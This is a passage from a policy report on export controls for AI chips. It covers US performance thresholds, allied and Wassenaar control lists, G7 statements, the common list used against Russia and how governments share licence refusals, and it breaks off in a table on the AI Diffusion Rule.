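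The H200 is at about three quarters of each limit. AMD's MI325X, the other chip the rule names, is much closer to both. Its datasheet speed of about 2,615 trillion dense 8-bit operations a second gives a TPP of about 20,920, less than half a percent below the limit, and its bandwidth is 6,000 gigabytes a second. BIS seems to have set the limits to include AMD's chip and exclude the next generation. Nvidia's B200 exceeds both limits, with a TPP of about 36,000 and a bandwidth of about 8,000 gigabytes a second.

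BIS's definition of total DRAM bandwidth covers connections to memory both inside the chip's package and on separate chips nearby. A company could try to lower the figure by describing some of its memory connections as links to other chips, so BIS requires any bandwidth between the processor and DRAM that is not counted in the link-speed figure to be counted in the memory figure. Applicants must report both figures, and a laboratory must check the link speed. This brings link speed back into the American rules, but without a limit.

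Paragraph c of 3A090 sets a separate test for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sold on its own. HBM consists of stacked DRAM dies and gives chips like the H200 their memory bandwidth. Exporting it to China requires a licence if its bandwidth exceeds 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre of the stack or package. A typical stack of HBM3, the generation used in the H100, supplies 819 gigabytes a second from about 110 square millimetres, or more than 7 per square millimetre. The GDDR6 memory in graphics cards supplies about 0.4 per square millimetre. Because the gap between the two types is so wide, this threshold is harder to design around than the TPP limits.

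The test applies whether or not the memory follows the industry's HBM standard, so a manufacturer can't avoid it by using a different name or format. It does not apply to HBM in the same package as a processor if the package's main function is processing. BIS judges those products by the processor's TPP and density.

### The legal definition of an advanced-node chip

American controls on chipmaking equipment rely on the term "advanced-node integrated circuit", which has separate criteria for logic chips and the two main types of memory. BIS uses the term in end-use controls, which can require a licence for equipment going to a factory that makes such chips.

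A logic chip is advanced-node if it has non-planar transistors or is made with a 16/14nm or smaller process. NAND flash memory is advanced-node if it has 128 or more layers.

DRAM has been harder to define. BIS originally used a half-pitch of 18nm or less, but half-pitch is open to interpretation, as Changxin's reported recalculation of its chips suggests. In December 2024 BIS switched to properties that an outside laboratory can measure more directly, including memory cell area, with a limit of 0.0019 square micrometres. This is nearly equivalent to the old limit, because a modern DRAM cell takes up about six times the square of the half-pitch, and 6 × 18² is 1,944 square nanometres, or about 0.0019 square micrometres.

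A month later BIS widened the definition. DRAM now counts as advanced-node if its cell area is below 0.0026 square micrometres, if it stores more than 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre, or if a die has more than 3,000 through-silicon vias. By the same calculation, the new cell-area limit corresponds to a half-pitch of about 21nm. Through-silicon vias are vertical connections that let manufacturers stack dies, so this criterion covers DRAM meant for HBM even if its cells are not especially small.

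### The Wassenaar measure and the allied lists

The Wassenaar Arrangement has had a common measure of computing performance for decades, but it was designed for supercomputers. In December 2005 its members agreed to replace an older formula with adjusted peak performance (APP), according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). The formula multiplies each processor's speed by a weight and adds up the results for the whole computer:

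*APP = (weight × speed) for processor 1 + (weight × speed) for processor 2 + ...*

The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which work on long rows of numbers at once, and 0.3 for others. The current Wassenaar limit is 70 weighted teraflops (WT). Only operations on numbers of 64 bits or more count towards the speed. Weather models and nuclear simulations need that precision, but AI models don't, and chip designers have been giving up 64-bit speed to make room for 8-bit and 4-bit operations.

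As a result, APP can rank AI hardware in the wrong order. A server with eight H100s does about 535 trillion 64-bit operations a second, so it exceeds 70 WT with either weight. A server with eight of Nvidia's newer B300s does only about 10 trillion, so its GPUs contribute at most 9 WT, yet each B300 has more than three times the TPP of an H100. A government that relied on APP alone would require a licence to export the H100 server but could allow the B300 server to be exported without one.

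The EU, Britain, Japan and Canada all base their computer entries on Wassenaar's, so they share this weakness. In 2024, Britain, Japan and Canada added their own entries for quantum computers and certain specialised chip technologies, but without a TPP limit. The EU added its own entries in 2025, including advanced computing circuits. The European Commission gave the example of field-programmable logic devices, chips that customers can reconfigure after buying them.

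| Jurisdiction | What the text measures | Value | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 3A090.a | TPP | 4,800 or more | Licence needed |
| | TPP and performance density | 1,600 or more, and 5.92 or more | Licence needed |
| United States, 3A090.b | TPP and performance density | 2,400 to under 4,800, and 1.6 to under 5.92 | Licence needed, with exceptions |
| | TPP and performance density | 1,600 or more, and 3.2 to under 5.92 | Licence needed, with exceptions |
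| United States, 3A090.c | HBM bandwidth density | Over 2 GB/s per mm² | Licence needed |
| United States, policy for China | TPP and total DRAM bandwidth | Under 21,000, and under 6,500 GB/s | Case-by-case review |
| United States, advanced-node logic | Transistor type or node | Non-planar, or 16/14nm and below | End-use controls |
| United States, advanced-node NAND | Layers | 128 or more | End-use controls |
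| United States, advanced-node DRAM | Cell area, density or vias | Under 0.0026 µm², over 0.20 Gb/mm², or over 3,000 | End-use controls |
| Wassenaar | APP of a computer | Over 70 WT | None until members adopt it |
| EU | APP, plus the 2025 entry for advanced computing circuits | Wassenaar's for APP | Licence needed |
| Britain, Japan, Canada | APP | Wassenaar's | Licence needed |
| | TPP | No limit in the 2024 additions | None |

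Wassenaar itself has no equivalent of TPP, performance density or HBM bandwidth density, so a common AI-chip threshold lacks the usual multilateral starting point.

### Chips designed to fall just below the line

Companies can use any numerical limit to work out what they can sell without a licence, and design chips to stay within it. Nvidia's A800 and H20 are the best-known examples, but Nvidia did the same with a gaming card. The RTX 4090 has a TPP of about 5,285, which is too high for the data-centre exemption, so Nvidia made a version for China, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700.

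A chip just under the limit is still weaker than one above it. An H20 has 15% of an H100's TPP, so a Chinese company would need almost seven H20s, plus the extra servers and electricity to run them, to get the same computing speed as one H100. If the limit is meant to make training large models slower and more expensive, the H20 is partly a sign that it works. BIS can also require companies to notify it of exports of chips near the limit, as it did for some of these chips in 2023.

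A threshold limits only the properties it measures, so designers will cut those and keep the others as high as they can. The A800 lost link speed but kept all of its computing speed, while the H20 lost computing speed but kept its memory bandwidth. Both remained useful for work that regulators did not anticipate when they set the original limits. Measuring several properties makes this kind of redesign harder, but it also makes the rule more complicated.

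The January 2026 policy has a more direct safeguard. According to its summary, it covers only chips already on sale in the United States when BIS published it, so a company can't design a new chip with a TPP of 20,999 and expect lenient treatment. Applicants must also explain any change in a chip's specifications since its launch. A group of governments could adopt the same rule, but they would have to agree on a cutoff date and on which market counts.

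### Fixed numbers and improving chips

The A100 came out in 2020 with a TPP of 4,992. At the end of 2026 the American limit is still 4,800, while the B300 has a TPP of roughly 54,000. The limit once separated the best data-centre chips from the rest, but it now also covers older chips and some expensive gaming cards.

American chip companies objected to this in 2025, when BIS planned to require licences for advanced chips worldwide under its AI Diffusion Rule. In its formal response, the Semiconductor Industry Association argued that the rule would cover "a vast array of mainstream computing products", including mature chips already in use around the world (SIA, 2025). BIS never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026, but the limits in 3A090 remain.

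Whether an old threshold is a problem depends on the control's purpose. If the aim is to keep China from reaching a fixed capability, such as training a model that can help design weapons, there is no reason to raise the limit just because newer chips are faster. It might even need to fall, since better algorithms let developers do more with the same hardware. If the aim is to preserve a lead of a few years, the limit should rise as the leading chips improve. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, took the second view when the agency relaxed its policy on the H200. "Export controls should evolve with changes in technology," he said in the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) press release.

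Governments can update numerical thresholds. Wassenaar has raised its APP limit more than ninetyfold since introducing the measure at 0.75 WT. It agreed one of those increases at its 2015 plenary, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary* implemented it in US rules the following year. These updates are slow compared with the roughly two years between generations of AI chips, and each increase needed every member's consent.

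A schedule written into the rule would avoid repeated negotiations, and 3A090 contains a small example of one. Foundries can show that a chip is outside paragraph a by attesting to a low transistor count. The limit is 30 billion transistors, but for chips without HBM it rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion for exports from 2029. The BIS text gives no figure for 2028, apparently by oversight. A schedule still requires guessing about future technology, and it would be awkward for governments that don't agree on whether the limit should rise.

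### Packages and clusters

Large AI models are trained on many chips, so a limit on single chips can miss their combined computing power. The Congressional Research Service warns that Chinese firms could combine several dies, known as chiplets, made with mature processes in one package to compete with more advanced chips.

The American formula mostly deals with this problem for finished products, because it adds up the TPP of all the processing units on the chip. The problem is harder for a foundry that makes only the dies. The foundry knows how large a die is and roughly how many transistors it has, but it may not know how fast the final product will be or how many dies the customer will put in it.

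In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) therefore reversed the burden of proof with a rule that told foundries to presume that certain advanced logic chips fall under paragraph a. BIS (2025) described it as providing "objective, bright-line rules". A foundry can overcome the presumption with performance figures from a trusted designer, or with the transistor count of the whole package if the foundry itself or an approved company does the packaging. It estimates the count by multiplying the area of each die by the number of transistors that the process can fit into a square millimetre.

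The H100 has 80 billion transistors, far above the 30 billion limit. At the same density, a package would reach the limit with about 305 square millimetres of silicon. Many large chips unrelated to AI could exceed that, so their designers would need to supply performance figures. In November 2026 BIS narrowed the ways designers in some countries can overcome the presumption.

Clusters need a different kind of limit, because a company can use thousands of chips without importing any. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley, says BIS had held since 2009 that selling remote computing power was not an export. A Chinese company could therefore rent controlled chips in a foreign data centre.

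The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, adds up TPP across a data centre. An exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt. Morrison Foerster notes that the total also covers "linked data centers", which share resources and balance work over a network, so an operator can't avoid the limit just by dividing its chips between two connected buildings.

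Twelve million TPP is the combined TPP of about 758 H200s or 222 B300s. That is small by the standards of the leading AI companies, some of which have clusters of more than 100,000 chips. It is also well below the combined TPP of the 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used for V3, which was about 32 million.

This is a good answer to the objection that chip limits ignore clusters, but it has gaps. It depends on what the exporter and the data centre know about their customers. It applies only to chips in 3A090 and related entries, so an operator can install any number of weaker chips outside those entries without triggering it. It also measures a cluster's speed but not how long a customer uses it. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours. On 750 H800s, just under the limit, the same work would take about five months instead of two.

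## Common statements and common lists: what the G7 has agreed

The G7 has no counterpart to the American limits on total processing performance (TPP). Its ministers and leaders have written about export controls several times since 2023, but their general statements do not define the controlled goods, set a numerical threshold, include a list or place a duty on exporters. The G7's measures against Russia do include a list, with chips at the top, so its members can agree on which goods to control in some circumstances.

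### The statements of 2023

Japan held the G7 presidency in 2023 and made economic security a main theme. In April the G7 trade ministers (2023) met by video and called export controls "a fundamental policy tool" against the diversion of militarily critical technology. They wanted to cooperate on controls for technologies "such as microelectronics and cyber surveillance systems", and to enforce controls better. This is about as direct as the G7's general statements get on chips, but microelectronics covers everything from a thermostat's controller to an Nvidia H100, and the ministers didn't say where in that range controls should begin.

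National governments were writing binding rules at the same time. Reuters' *G7 trade ministers hold first meeting of year amid global trade tension* (2023) reported that the meeting came days after Japan announced restrictions on some chipmaking equipment, in line with American policy. Japan's rules named the equipment, but the G7 ministers supported such controls politically without naming any equipment or chips.

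At their Hiroshima summit in May, the leaders issued the G7 Leaders' *Statement on Economic Resilience and Economic Security* (2023). They promised to keep controlling a "clearly defined, narrow set of sensitive technologies" without unduly affecting wider trade. Although they called the set clearly defined, they neither defined it nor cited a document that does. They probably meant the members' own control lists. They also promised further action on exports and investment "corresponding to the circumstances of each country", and said they would seek to align their approaches "where feasible".

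The word "narrow" may matter more than "clearly defined". It resembles the "small yard and high fence" approach of Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, who had argued for strict controls on a small number of technologies. An ally could cite the word to object when a US threshold starts to cover gaming graphics cards.

The leaders were more specific about economic coercion, in which one country uses trade to punish another for its policies. They launched a Coordination Platform on Economic Coercion, through which members would give each other early warning, consult regularly and consider joint responses. They also promised to share information and strengthen multilateral cooperation on export controls, but they created no similar platform for doing so.

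The main Hiroshima communiqué adds little on chips. According to the trade publication Export Compliance Daily (2023), the leaders repeated the trade ministers' description of export controls as a fundamental policy tool. In a passage on disarmament, they recognised "the central role of multilateral export control regimes" (US government, Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents). The relevant regime for chips is the Wassenaar Arrangement, so the leaders left the common list to a group in which Russia has a veto, even as they condemned Russia's war.

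The trade ministers met again in Osaka and Sakai in late October, less than two weeks after the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its new limits on TPP and performance density. The G7 trade ministers' October statement (2023) doesn't mention those limits. It refers to semiconductors once, alongside critical minerals and batteries, as goods that need resilient supply chains. It also mentions export controls once, where the ministers "note with concern the recent export control measures on critical minerals". That summer, China had begun requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, which chipmakers use.

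### From Apulia to Évian

At the Apulia summit in June 2024, the G7 treated export controls as an administrative matter. According to the White House's *The 2024 G7 Summit in Apulia, Italy* (2024), the members were updating their "respective tools" to protect sensitive technologies and "coordinating to streamline the implementation of export controls". The White House did not explain whether streamlining meant easier licences for trade between allies, faster enforcement or less paperwork. The word "respective" again suggests that each member keeps its own rules.

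The G7 has no chip threshold, although its leaders are willing to publish numbers on other subjects. In the Apulia communiqué, they set a goal of 1,500 gigawatts of energy storage by 2030 and promised to support methane cuts of at least 35 percent. Such targets are easier to agree on because a country that misses one faces little more than embarrassment, whereas a chip threshold would affect exporters' sales as soon as members wrote it into law.

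The G7 Research Group, which grades how well members keep their promises, assessed an export-control commitment from the Apulia summit under non-proliferation. This suggests the commitment was closer to traditional arms control than to the competition over AI chips.

Export controls were less prominent under Canada's presidency in 2025. The Government of Canada's *Minister Sidhu Advances Canada’s Trade Priorities with G7 Trade Ministers* (2025) describes the trade ministers' June meeting as a discussion of how trade could support growth and jobs. The leaders' summit at Kananaskis produced texts on quantum technology and on AI for prosperity, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the industry ministry. Supply chain security was one of five topics when G7 industry and digital ministers met in Montréal that December, but their declaration does not cover export thresholds.

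The French Foreign Ministry's *First Trade Ministers’ Meeting Under the French G7 Presidency* lists France's trade priorities for 2026 as overcapacity and non-market practices, resilient value chains, reform of the trading system, and cross-border electronic commerce, but not export controls.

In their communiqué of 6 May 2026, the G7 trade ministers mentioned "technology leakage" at the end of a sentence about supply chain vulnerabilities. They were far more specific about critical minerals, naming possible instruments including price floors, quotas, joint purchasing and systems for tracing where materials come from, but they didn't commit to using any of them.

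The ministers also condemned coercion through "arbitrary export restrictions", notably on minerals. In June the G7 leaders' growth statement from Évian (2026) called on all countries to avoid such restrictions, in a passage mainly about energy and other commodities. The word "arbitrary" lets G7 members criticise China's mineral controls while keeping their own chip controls, but neither text defines it. A published technical threshold would make it easier for the G7 to show that its own controls are not arbitrary, because any exporter could read it and calculate whether a chip is controlled. Exporters could not do this with the letter that BIS sent Nvidia about the H20 in 2025.

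The only clause on semiconductors in the G7 digital ministers' declaration of 29 May 2026 welcomes the continued work of the officials' group on chips. In the same declaration, the ministers adopted a "shared language" for AI openness, meaning how much of an AI model its developer makes public. The French government's *Présidence française du G7 filière numérique* (2026) explains that terms such as "open weights" had no single meaning, so companies could call their models open without deserving the label. The G7 can therefore agree on technical vocabulary within a year, but the openness terms do not determine whether a company may export its product.

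The table includes the G7's 2024 guidance on Russia for comparison. A duty here means one that the text itself imposes on exporters.

| G7 text | Closest reference to chip controls | Definition | Number | List | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade ministers, April 2023 | Cooperation on controls for microelectronics | No | No | No | No |
| Leaders' economic security statement, May 2023 | "Narrow set" of sensitive technologies | No | No | No | No |
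| Trade ministers, October 2023 | Chips as supply-chain goods | No | No | No | No |
| Leaders at Apulia, June 2024 | Streamlined implementation of controls | No | No | No | No |
| Guidance on Russia for industry, September 2024 | Goods at risk of diversion to Russia | By customs code | No performance limit | Yes | No |
| Industry and digital ministers, December 2025 | Guidance on trustworthy supply chains | No | No | No | No |
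| Trade ministers, May 2026 | "Technology leakage" | No | No | No | No |
| Digital ministers, May 2026 | Continued work of the chip group | No | No | No | No |
| Leaders' growth statement, June 2026 | "Technology leakage" | No | No | No | No |

### The Semiconductors Points of Contact Group

The G7 officials' group on semiconductors would be an obvious place to work out a definition. The G7 industry, technology and digital ministers (2024) welcomed its creation in Verona and Trento in March 2024. They gave it four main subjects, which were priorities for early-stage industrial research, sustainable manufacturing, the effects of non-market policies, and channels for coordination in a crisis. The group was to draw on the OECD's Semiconductor Informal Exchange Network and consult industry and academia.

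The group's four subjects do not include export controls. The ministers described its remit as "including but not limited to" those subjects, so the group could take up chip thresholds without a new mandate, but there is no published sign that it has.

The group met on 26 September 2024 at the Cambridge headquarters of Arm, the British company whose processor designs are in most smartphones. The University of Cambridge said the meeting was about the industry's future priorities and repeated the four points of the remit. People from the university and local chip companies also took part in the events.

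Two weeks later, industry and technology ministers meeting in Rome endorsed the group's first results. According to the G7 chair's summary (2024), the group would coordinate research on making chips more energy-efficient and their manufacturing more resilient, and would explore staff exchanges in both areas. The ministers also endorsed a mechanism for sharing information in a crisis, open to all members, which is the group's most practical achievement so far. It is meant to help members respond to disruptions, and nothing in the summary indicates that they would use it to report licence applications or refusals.

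The Rome summary also cites the leaders' call at Apulia for coordination on "relevant criteria" that go beyond economic factors. These criteria relate to the G7's principles for reliable supply chains, which include transparency, diversification and trustworthiness. They would help a government or company choose suppliers, and are not the start of a common export standard.

Canada continued the group's work in 2025. ventureLAB's *G7 Representatives Gather in Markham and Toronto to Strengthen Global Semiconductor Partnerships* (2025) describes a forum for officials, companies and academics that the technology incubator hosted in Markham on 3 June. Canada's industry ministry led the forum, with support from the National Research Council and Global Affairs Canada. Global Affairs Canada issues the country's export permits, so officials who knew about licensing may have attended, but ventureLAB's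 account covers supply chains, research and investment.

The group met again in September in Berlin and in Dresden, the centre of Germany's chip industry. C2MI (2026), a microelectronics research centre in Quebec, reports that its chief executive attended the forums in Markham and Dresden to represent Canadian expertise in chip manufacturing and quantum technology.

The G7 ministers in Montréal reported that the group had agreed by December to explore guidance for trustworthy supply chains, with "technical and non-technical considerations", as well as measures to influence demand and ways to attract more investment. The group also wanted research organisations to coordinate more across borders. Technical guidance could eventually give members shared terms for describing chips.

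Those terms would probably help little with export controls, because the group focuses mainly on different chips. At Apulia the White House listed mature-node semiconductors among the sectors in which it accused China of harmful overcapacity, and the group's interest in non-market practices and demand fits that complaint. Its guidance would address whether to buy the older chips that China makes in large quantities, while export controls mostly address whether to sell China the advanced chips that it can't make well enough itself. A government could agree with all its partners about buying older chips and still disagree with them about selling China the H200.

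Export thresholds do not appear in the group's remit, the accounts of its 2024 and 2025 meetings, the Rome and Montréal results or the 2026 declaration that extended its work. Officials may have raised the subject in private, since the G7 doesn't publish minutes of the group's meetings. But the group reports to industry and digital ministers and does some of its work with companies present, so it would be an odd place to discuss which products to keep from China.

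The group's plans under France are less clear. The French digital programme for 2026 lists four working meetings and several online sessions before the ministers' meeting in May. None of them was specifically for the chip group, although it could have met separately. The United States, which takes over the presidency in 2027, has also been building its own coalition on chip supply chains, Pax Silica. France and seven other EU countries had reservations in March about opening talks on joining it, according to Agence Europe's *‘Pax Silica’ and semi-conductors* (2026).

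### The common list for Russia

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the G7 countries and their partners restricted chip exports to Russia much more broadly than any country has restricted those to China. BIS calls the countries with aligned controls the Global Export Control Coalition. Its 39 members include the G7 countries, every EU member state, South Korea and Taiwan, so it includes the most important chip producers outside the G7.

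The United States gave other governments a strong reason to align their controls. It required licences for certain goods that foreign companies made with American technology and sent to Russia, but exempted countries that adopted substantially similar controls. Governments that did so kept control over their exporters' licences, while companies elsewhere needed licences from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

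Russia kept obtaining Western chips through traders in countries outside the coalition, including China, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. Investigators who took apart missiles and drones recovered in Ukraine found many ordinary commercial components. The United States, the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom used this evidence and trade data to draw up the Common High Priority List of goods that Russia most needs for its weapons. They published it in 2023 and expanded it in stages, to 50 items by February 2024.

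Each item is an HS code, a number from the Harmonized System that customs authorities use to classify traded goods. The first six digits mean the same thing worldwide, so an exporter in Japan and a customs officer in Kazakhstan can refer to the same category. The list ranks the codes in tiers. The top tier has four codes, which together cover all integrated circuits. Russia depends on these chips for precision-guided weapons, makes few of them itself and has relatively few foreign manufacturers to buy from. Lower tiers cover other electronics, mechanical parts such as bearings, equipment for making and testing electronics, and machine tools.

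| HS code | Category | A simple example | An advanced example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8542.31 | Processors and controllers | Microcontroller for a washing machine | The processor in an AI accelerator |
| 8542.32 | Memories | Small flash chip | High-bandwidth memory |
| 8542.33 | Amplifiers | Audio amplifier for a radio | Amplifier for a radar receiver |
| 8542.39 | Other integrated circuits | Voltage regulator | High-speed data converter |

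The list of codes is binding only through domestic law, and each jurisdiction decides what exporters must do about the listed goods. The United States requires a licence to send any of them to Russia. The EU copied the list into an annex of its Russia sanctions. When its exporters sell the listed goods to most countries outside a group of partners, the contract must forbid re-export to Russia.

In 2023 the G7 also set up a sub-working group on export control enforcement, in which officials share information about evasion. The group published joint guidance for industry in September 2024. The guidance reproduces the Common High Priority List, describes warning signs of evasion, and recommends checks and screening tools. One warning sign is a buyer of listed goods that was founded after the invasion and is based outside the coalition. Another is a customer who will not say what the goods are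 for.

The guidance creates no new offence, so a company does not break the law merely by skipping one of the recommended checks. But under American rules, an exporter who deliberately ignores warning signs may be treated as knowing where the goods were going, and the guidance makes it harder to claim that the signs were obscure.

The G7 has also had some influence on binding measures against Russia. In June 2024 the White House said that "G7 commitments" had guided a new round of American sanctions and export controls. These included steps against shell companies that divert goods and tighter restrictions on firms that supply Russia with American-branded products made overseas. The US government wrote and enforced these rules to serve a purpose the G7 members had agreed on.

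### Why the Russian method does not give a chip threshold

The Russian case shows that G7 members can agree on a common list that includes semiconductors. They did so within about two years of the invasion of Ukraine and brought in many other governments. However, the list's design depends on the aim of the controls.

The coalition wanted to stop almost all trade with Russia in the listed goods. A washing-machine microcontroller can also help guide a drone, so there was little harm in a category that included both cheap and expensive chips. The governments could therefore use existing customs codes and avoid a long negotiation about technical parameters, such as how fast a processor had to be before it became dangerous.

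American controls on China, by contrast, try to stop some chips while letting most of the trade continue, so they need to distinguish between products that share a customs code. Code 8542.31 is too broad for this, because it covers all "processors and controllers", from microcontrollers that cost less than a dollar to AI processors that cost thousands. High-bandwidth memory also shares a code with the flash chips used in toys.

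A code-based control on exports to China would catch a large amount of harmless trade. China imported about 549 billion integrated circuits in 2024, worth roughly $385 billion, or about 70 cents each. If G7 members applied the four top-tier codes to China as they do to Russia, they would restrict all of those chips to control the tiny fraction they are targeting.

The codes would also miss some AI hardware. Companies usually ship AI processors mounted on boards or inside servers, and customs authorities generally classify these as computers or computer parts, under headings 8471 and 8473. The Common High Priority List includes some computer codes, but not 8473.30, which covers many accelerator boards. This gap would be serious in a rule meant to control AI processors, but it matters less for Russia, since most members' wider sanctions cover advanced computing goods.

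Governments could ask the World Customs Organization, which maintains the Harmonized System, for a separate code for AI processors. The organization normally revises the system about every five years, and the next edition takes effect in 2028, so a new code would arrive after several more generations of chips. Negotiators would still have to decide which products it covered, and if they used TPP, they would again have to negotiate a threshold. Countries can add their own digits after the first six much sooner, but those digits are not common to all countries.

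The members also had much less to lose in Russia. The Semiconductor Industry Association estimated in 2022 that Russia bought less than 0.1% of the world's chips. The invasion gave governments a clear political reason to cut off that market, and they then learned which components mattered from weapons recovered in Ukraine. The case for controlling AI chips depends more on forecasts that allies can reasonably dispute, such as how much computing power China's military or its leading AI companies will need and what they will do with it.

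Parts of the system used against Russia would still be useful for AI chips. Smugglers move these chips through third countries too, so the warning signs in the 2024 guidance largely apply: new companies with no trading history, vague descriptions of use, and sudden changes of delivery address. Customs codes could also help officers choose which shipments to inspect. Under code 8542.31, a declaration of a few hundred processors at several thousand dollars each is very different from one of a million microcontrollers. An officer who opened the first shipment would still need the chip's specifications, and a TPP limit in the law, to know whether it required a licence.

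## Export notifications and licensing metrics

Governments need licensing records to tell whether a buyer that failed to get a licence in one country has tried another, and how much computing power China has bought in total. Customs codes can help an officer pick out individual suspicious shipments, but they don't provide this information. Most licensing records stay inside the government that creates them.

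An "export notification" can be a report that an exporter sends its own government before shipping, one government's notice to others that it has refused a licence, or totals that a government publishes later. Working systems exist for each type, but neither the G7 nor the OECD has published any such scheme for chips.

### Notice before shipping

Since November 2023, the US Notified Advanced Computing exception has let companies send certain AI chips to China without a full licence if they first notify the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). It covers the weaker data-centre chips in paragraph b of entry 3A090, as well as faster chips not designed or marketed for data centres. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card, for example, can qualify unless another rule, such as the Entity List, requires a licence for the buyer.

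The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes the notification procedure in *Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)* (November 2024 version). The exporter files a notification at least 25 calendar days before shipping, giving the chip's total processing performance (TPP) and performance density and attaching a datasheet or other evidence of how the maker designed and marketed the chip. BIS then has 25 days to say whether the exporter needs a licence. If BIS has not contacted the exporter by then, its online tracking system issues either a confirmation number, which the exporter enters in its customs filing, or an instruction to apply for a licence. The 25-day count pauses if the government's funding lapses.

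Exporters therefore can't treat the 25 days as a formality. *BIS Clarifies Notification and Licensing Requirements* (McClafferty and Mince, 2024) warned companies not to expect routine approval, because BIS intended to review the transactions for national security.

The notifications would make poor export statistics because one notification can cover several shipments to the same user, and the exporter can base the quantity and value on estimates of future sales. Customs filings are a better record of actual shipments. In March 2024, the US Census Bureau announced two new filing codes for exports under the exception, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Census Issues AES Codes for Exports Under BIS License Exception NAC* (2024). BIS soon moved the exports that need no advance notice into a separate exception (Census Bureau, *Update to License Code C68 (NAC) (NO notification required)*).

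### Notice of a refusal

Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement tell each other about licences they refuse for exports to non-members. For ordinary dual-use items, they do this twice a year, in aggregate and normally without naming the buyer. For items on a shorter sensitive list, they report each refusal individually and name the buyer, preferably within 30 days and no later than 60. Another member may still approve essentially the same sale of a sensitive item, but if it does so within three years, it has to tell the rest.

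Under the EU's stricter system, a member state that refuses a dual-use licence notifies the other members and the European Commission through a secure electronic system. Before granting a licence, a member must check whether another has refused an essentially identical transaction. If so, it must consult the country that refused, which has ten working days to say whether the two transactions match. The country considering the licence can still approve the export, but must explain its decision to the other members.

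The duty to consult matters commercially. A refusal notice reveals a buyer to other governments, and without a rule against undercutting, a company in another country could make the sale.

### Published totals

The EU also publishes annual figures. According to the European Commission's *Report highlights EU's continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026), member states authorised dual-use exports worth €77.6 billion in 2024, up from €71 billion in 2023. The 2024 total was 3% of all EU goods exports. Member states refused 487 transactions on security grounds.

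China was the largest destination, with 25% of the value, followed by the United States with 21%, Britain and South Korea with 7% each, and Ukraine with 3%. Many dual-use items are ordinary industrial goods, which may help explain China's share. These figures combine chips with machine tools, chemicals and everything else on the list, so they do not show how many AI chips or chipmaking machines went to China.

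They also came out in June 2026, about 18 months after the end of the year they cover. In that time, the United States required a licence for Nvidia's H20 and relaxed its policy on the H200. Annual totals are useful for public accountability, but a licensing officer could not use them to catch a buyer trying one country after another.

Even a current count of refusals is hard to interpret, because companies seldom apply for licences they expect a government to refuse. When BIS moved the H200 to case-by-case review in January 2026, it predicted about 100 more applications a year for this reason. If BIS refused 30 of those, its refusal count would rise even though its policy had become more lenient.

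### Who learns about a refused H200 licence

Suppose an American supplier applies to BIS for a license to send 800 H200 chips to a Chinese cloud company. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy can see the application during the review. If BIS intends to refuse, it tells the supplier, which then has 20 days to respond. The Chinese company presumably learns of this from the supplier.

When the United States refuses an export licence for a chip under its total processing performance (TPP) limits, no system automatically notifies the Dutch or Japanese government. Those limits have no Wassenaar equivalent, so the refusal is outside the Wassenaar exchange unless a Wassenaar entry also covers the chip. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could choose to tell its allies informally, case by case.

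The Chinese company next approaches a Dutch distributor that has 100 servers with eight H200s each. The servers exceed Wassenaar's limit for computers, which the EU has adopted, so the distributor needs a Dutch licence. It also needs an American licence, because the United States claims authority over the chips abroad. The January 2026 US policy kept the presumption of denial for re-exports from other countries. If the Dutch authority also refuses, many more people will learn of its decision than learned of the American one.

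| Who | American refusal of 800 chips | Dutch refusal of 100 servers |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant | Before the final decision | With the decision |
| Other EU members and the Commission | No automatic notice | Soon after, through the EU system |
| Wassenaar members outside the EU | No automatic notice | In a half-yearly summary, normally without the buyer's name |
| Taiwan | No automatic notice | No automatic notice |
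| OECD and G7 bodies | No known channel | No known channel |
| The public | Only if someone discloses it | As one of several hundred refusals in an annual total |

If a buyer whose order was refused a Dutch export licence then tried a German distributor, the German authority would find the refusal and have to consult the Dutch. If the buyer tried a British distributor, the British authority might have only Wassenaar's half-yearly summary, which would be little help without the buyer's name. Russia also belongs to Wassenaar, which gives the other members a good reason to keep their notices brief.

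American law generally keeps licence information confidential unless the government decides that disclosure is in the national interest. Congress, unlike allied governments, has a right to see more than the public can. A 2025 law requires annual reports to Congress on licence applications involving certain Chinese and other restricted companies.

### Value, chip counts and total computing power

To share licence data, governments would also have to agree on what to count. The EU's report uses monetary value, which officials can add up across very different goods. But value is a poor measure of an AI chip's capability, since prices depend on demand and usually fall as a chip ages. A government that approved the same value of exports two years in a row could have approved far more computing power in the second year.

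Counting chips avoids the problem of prices but treats fast and slow chips alike. A thousand H20s have a combined TPP of about 2.4 million, compared with about 15.8 million for a thousand H200s and about 54 million for a thousand of Nvidia's newer B300s.

The Biden administration tried to limit total TPP instead. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security published the AI Diffusion Rule, titled *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. It would have limited most countries outside a group of close allies to 790 million TPP each for 2025 through 2027, or about 49,900 H100s, but it was never enforced.

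Applicants still had to add up the total processing performance (TPP) of every chip in an order and file a separate application for each country with a limit, according to a copy of the regulations on the website CustomsMobile, last checked in August 2026. An order of 10,000 H200s would total about 158 million TPP, a fifth of a country's limit. The same number of B300s would use more than two thirds of it.

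The rule used TPP for several other limits too:

| Limit in the AI Diffusion Rule | TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
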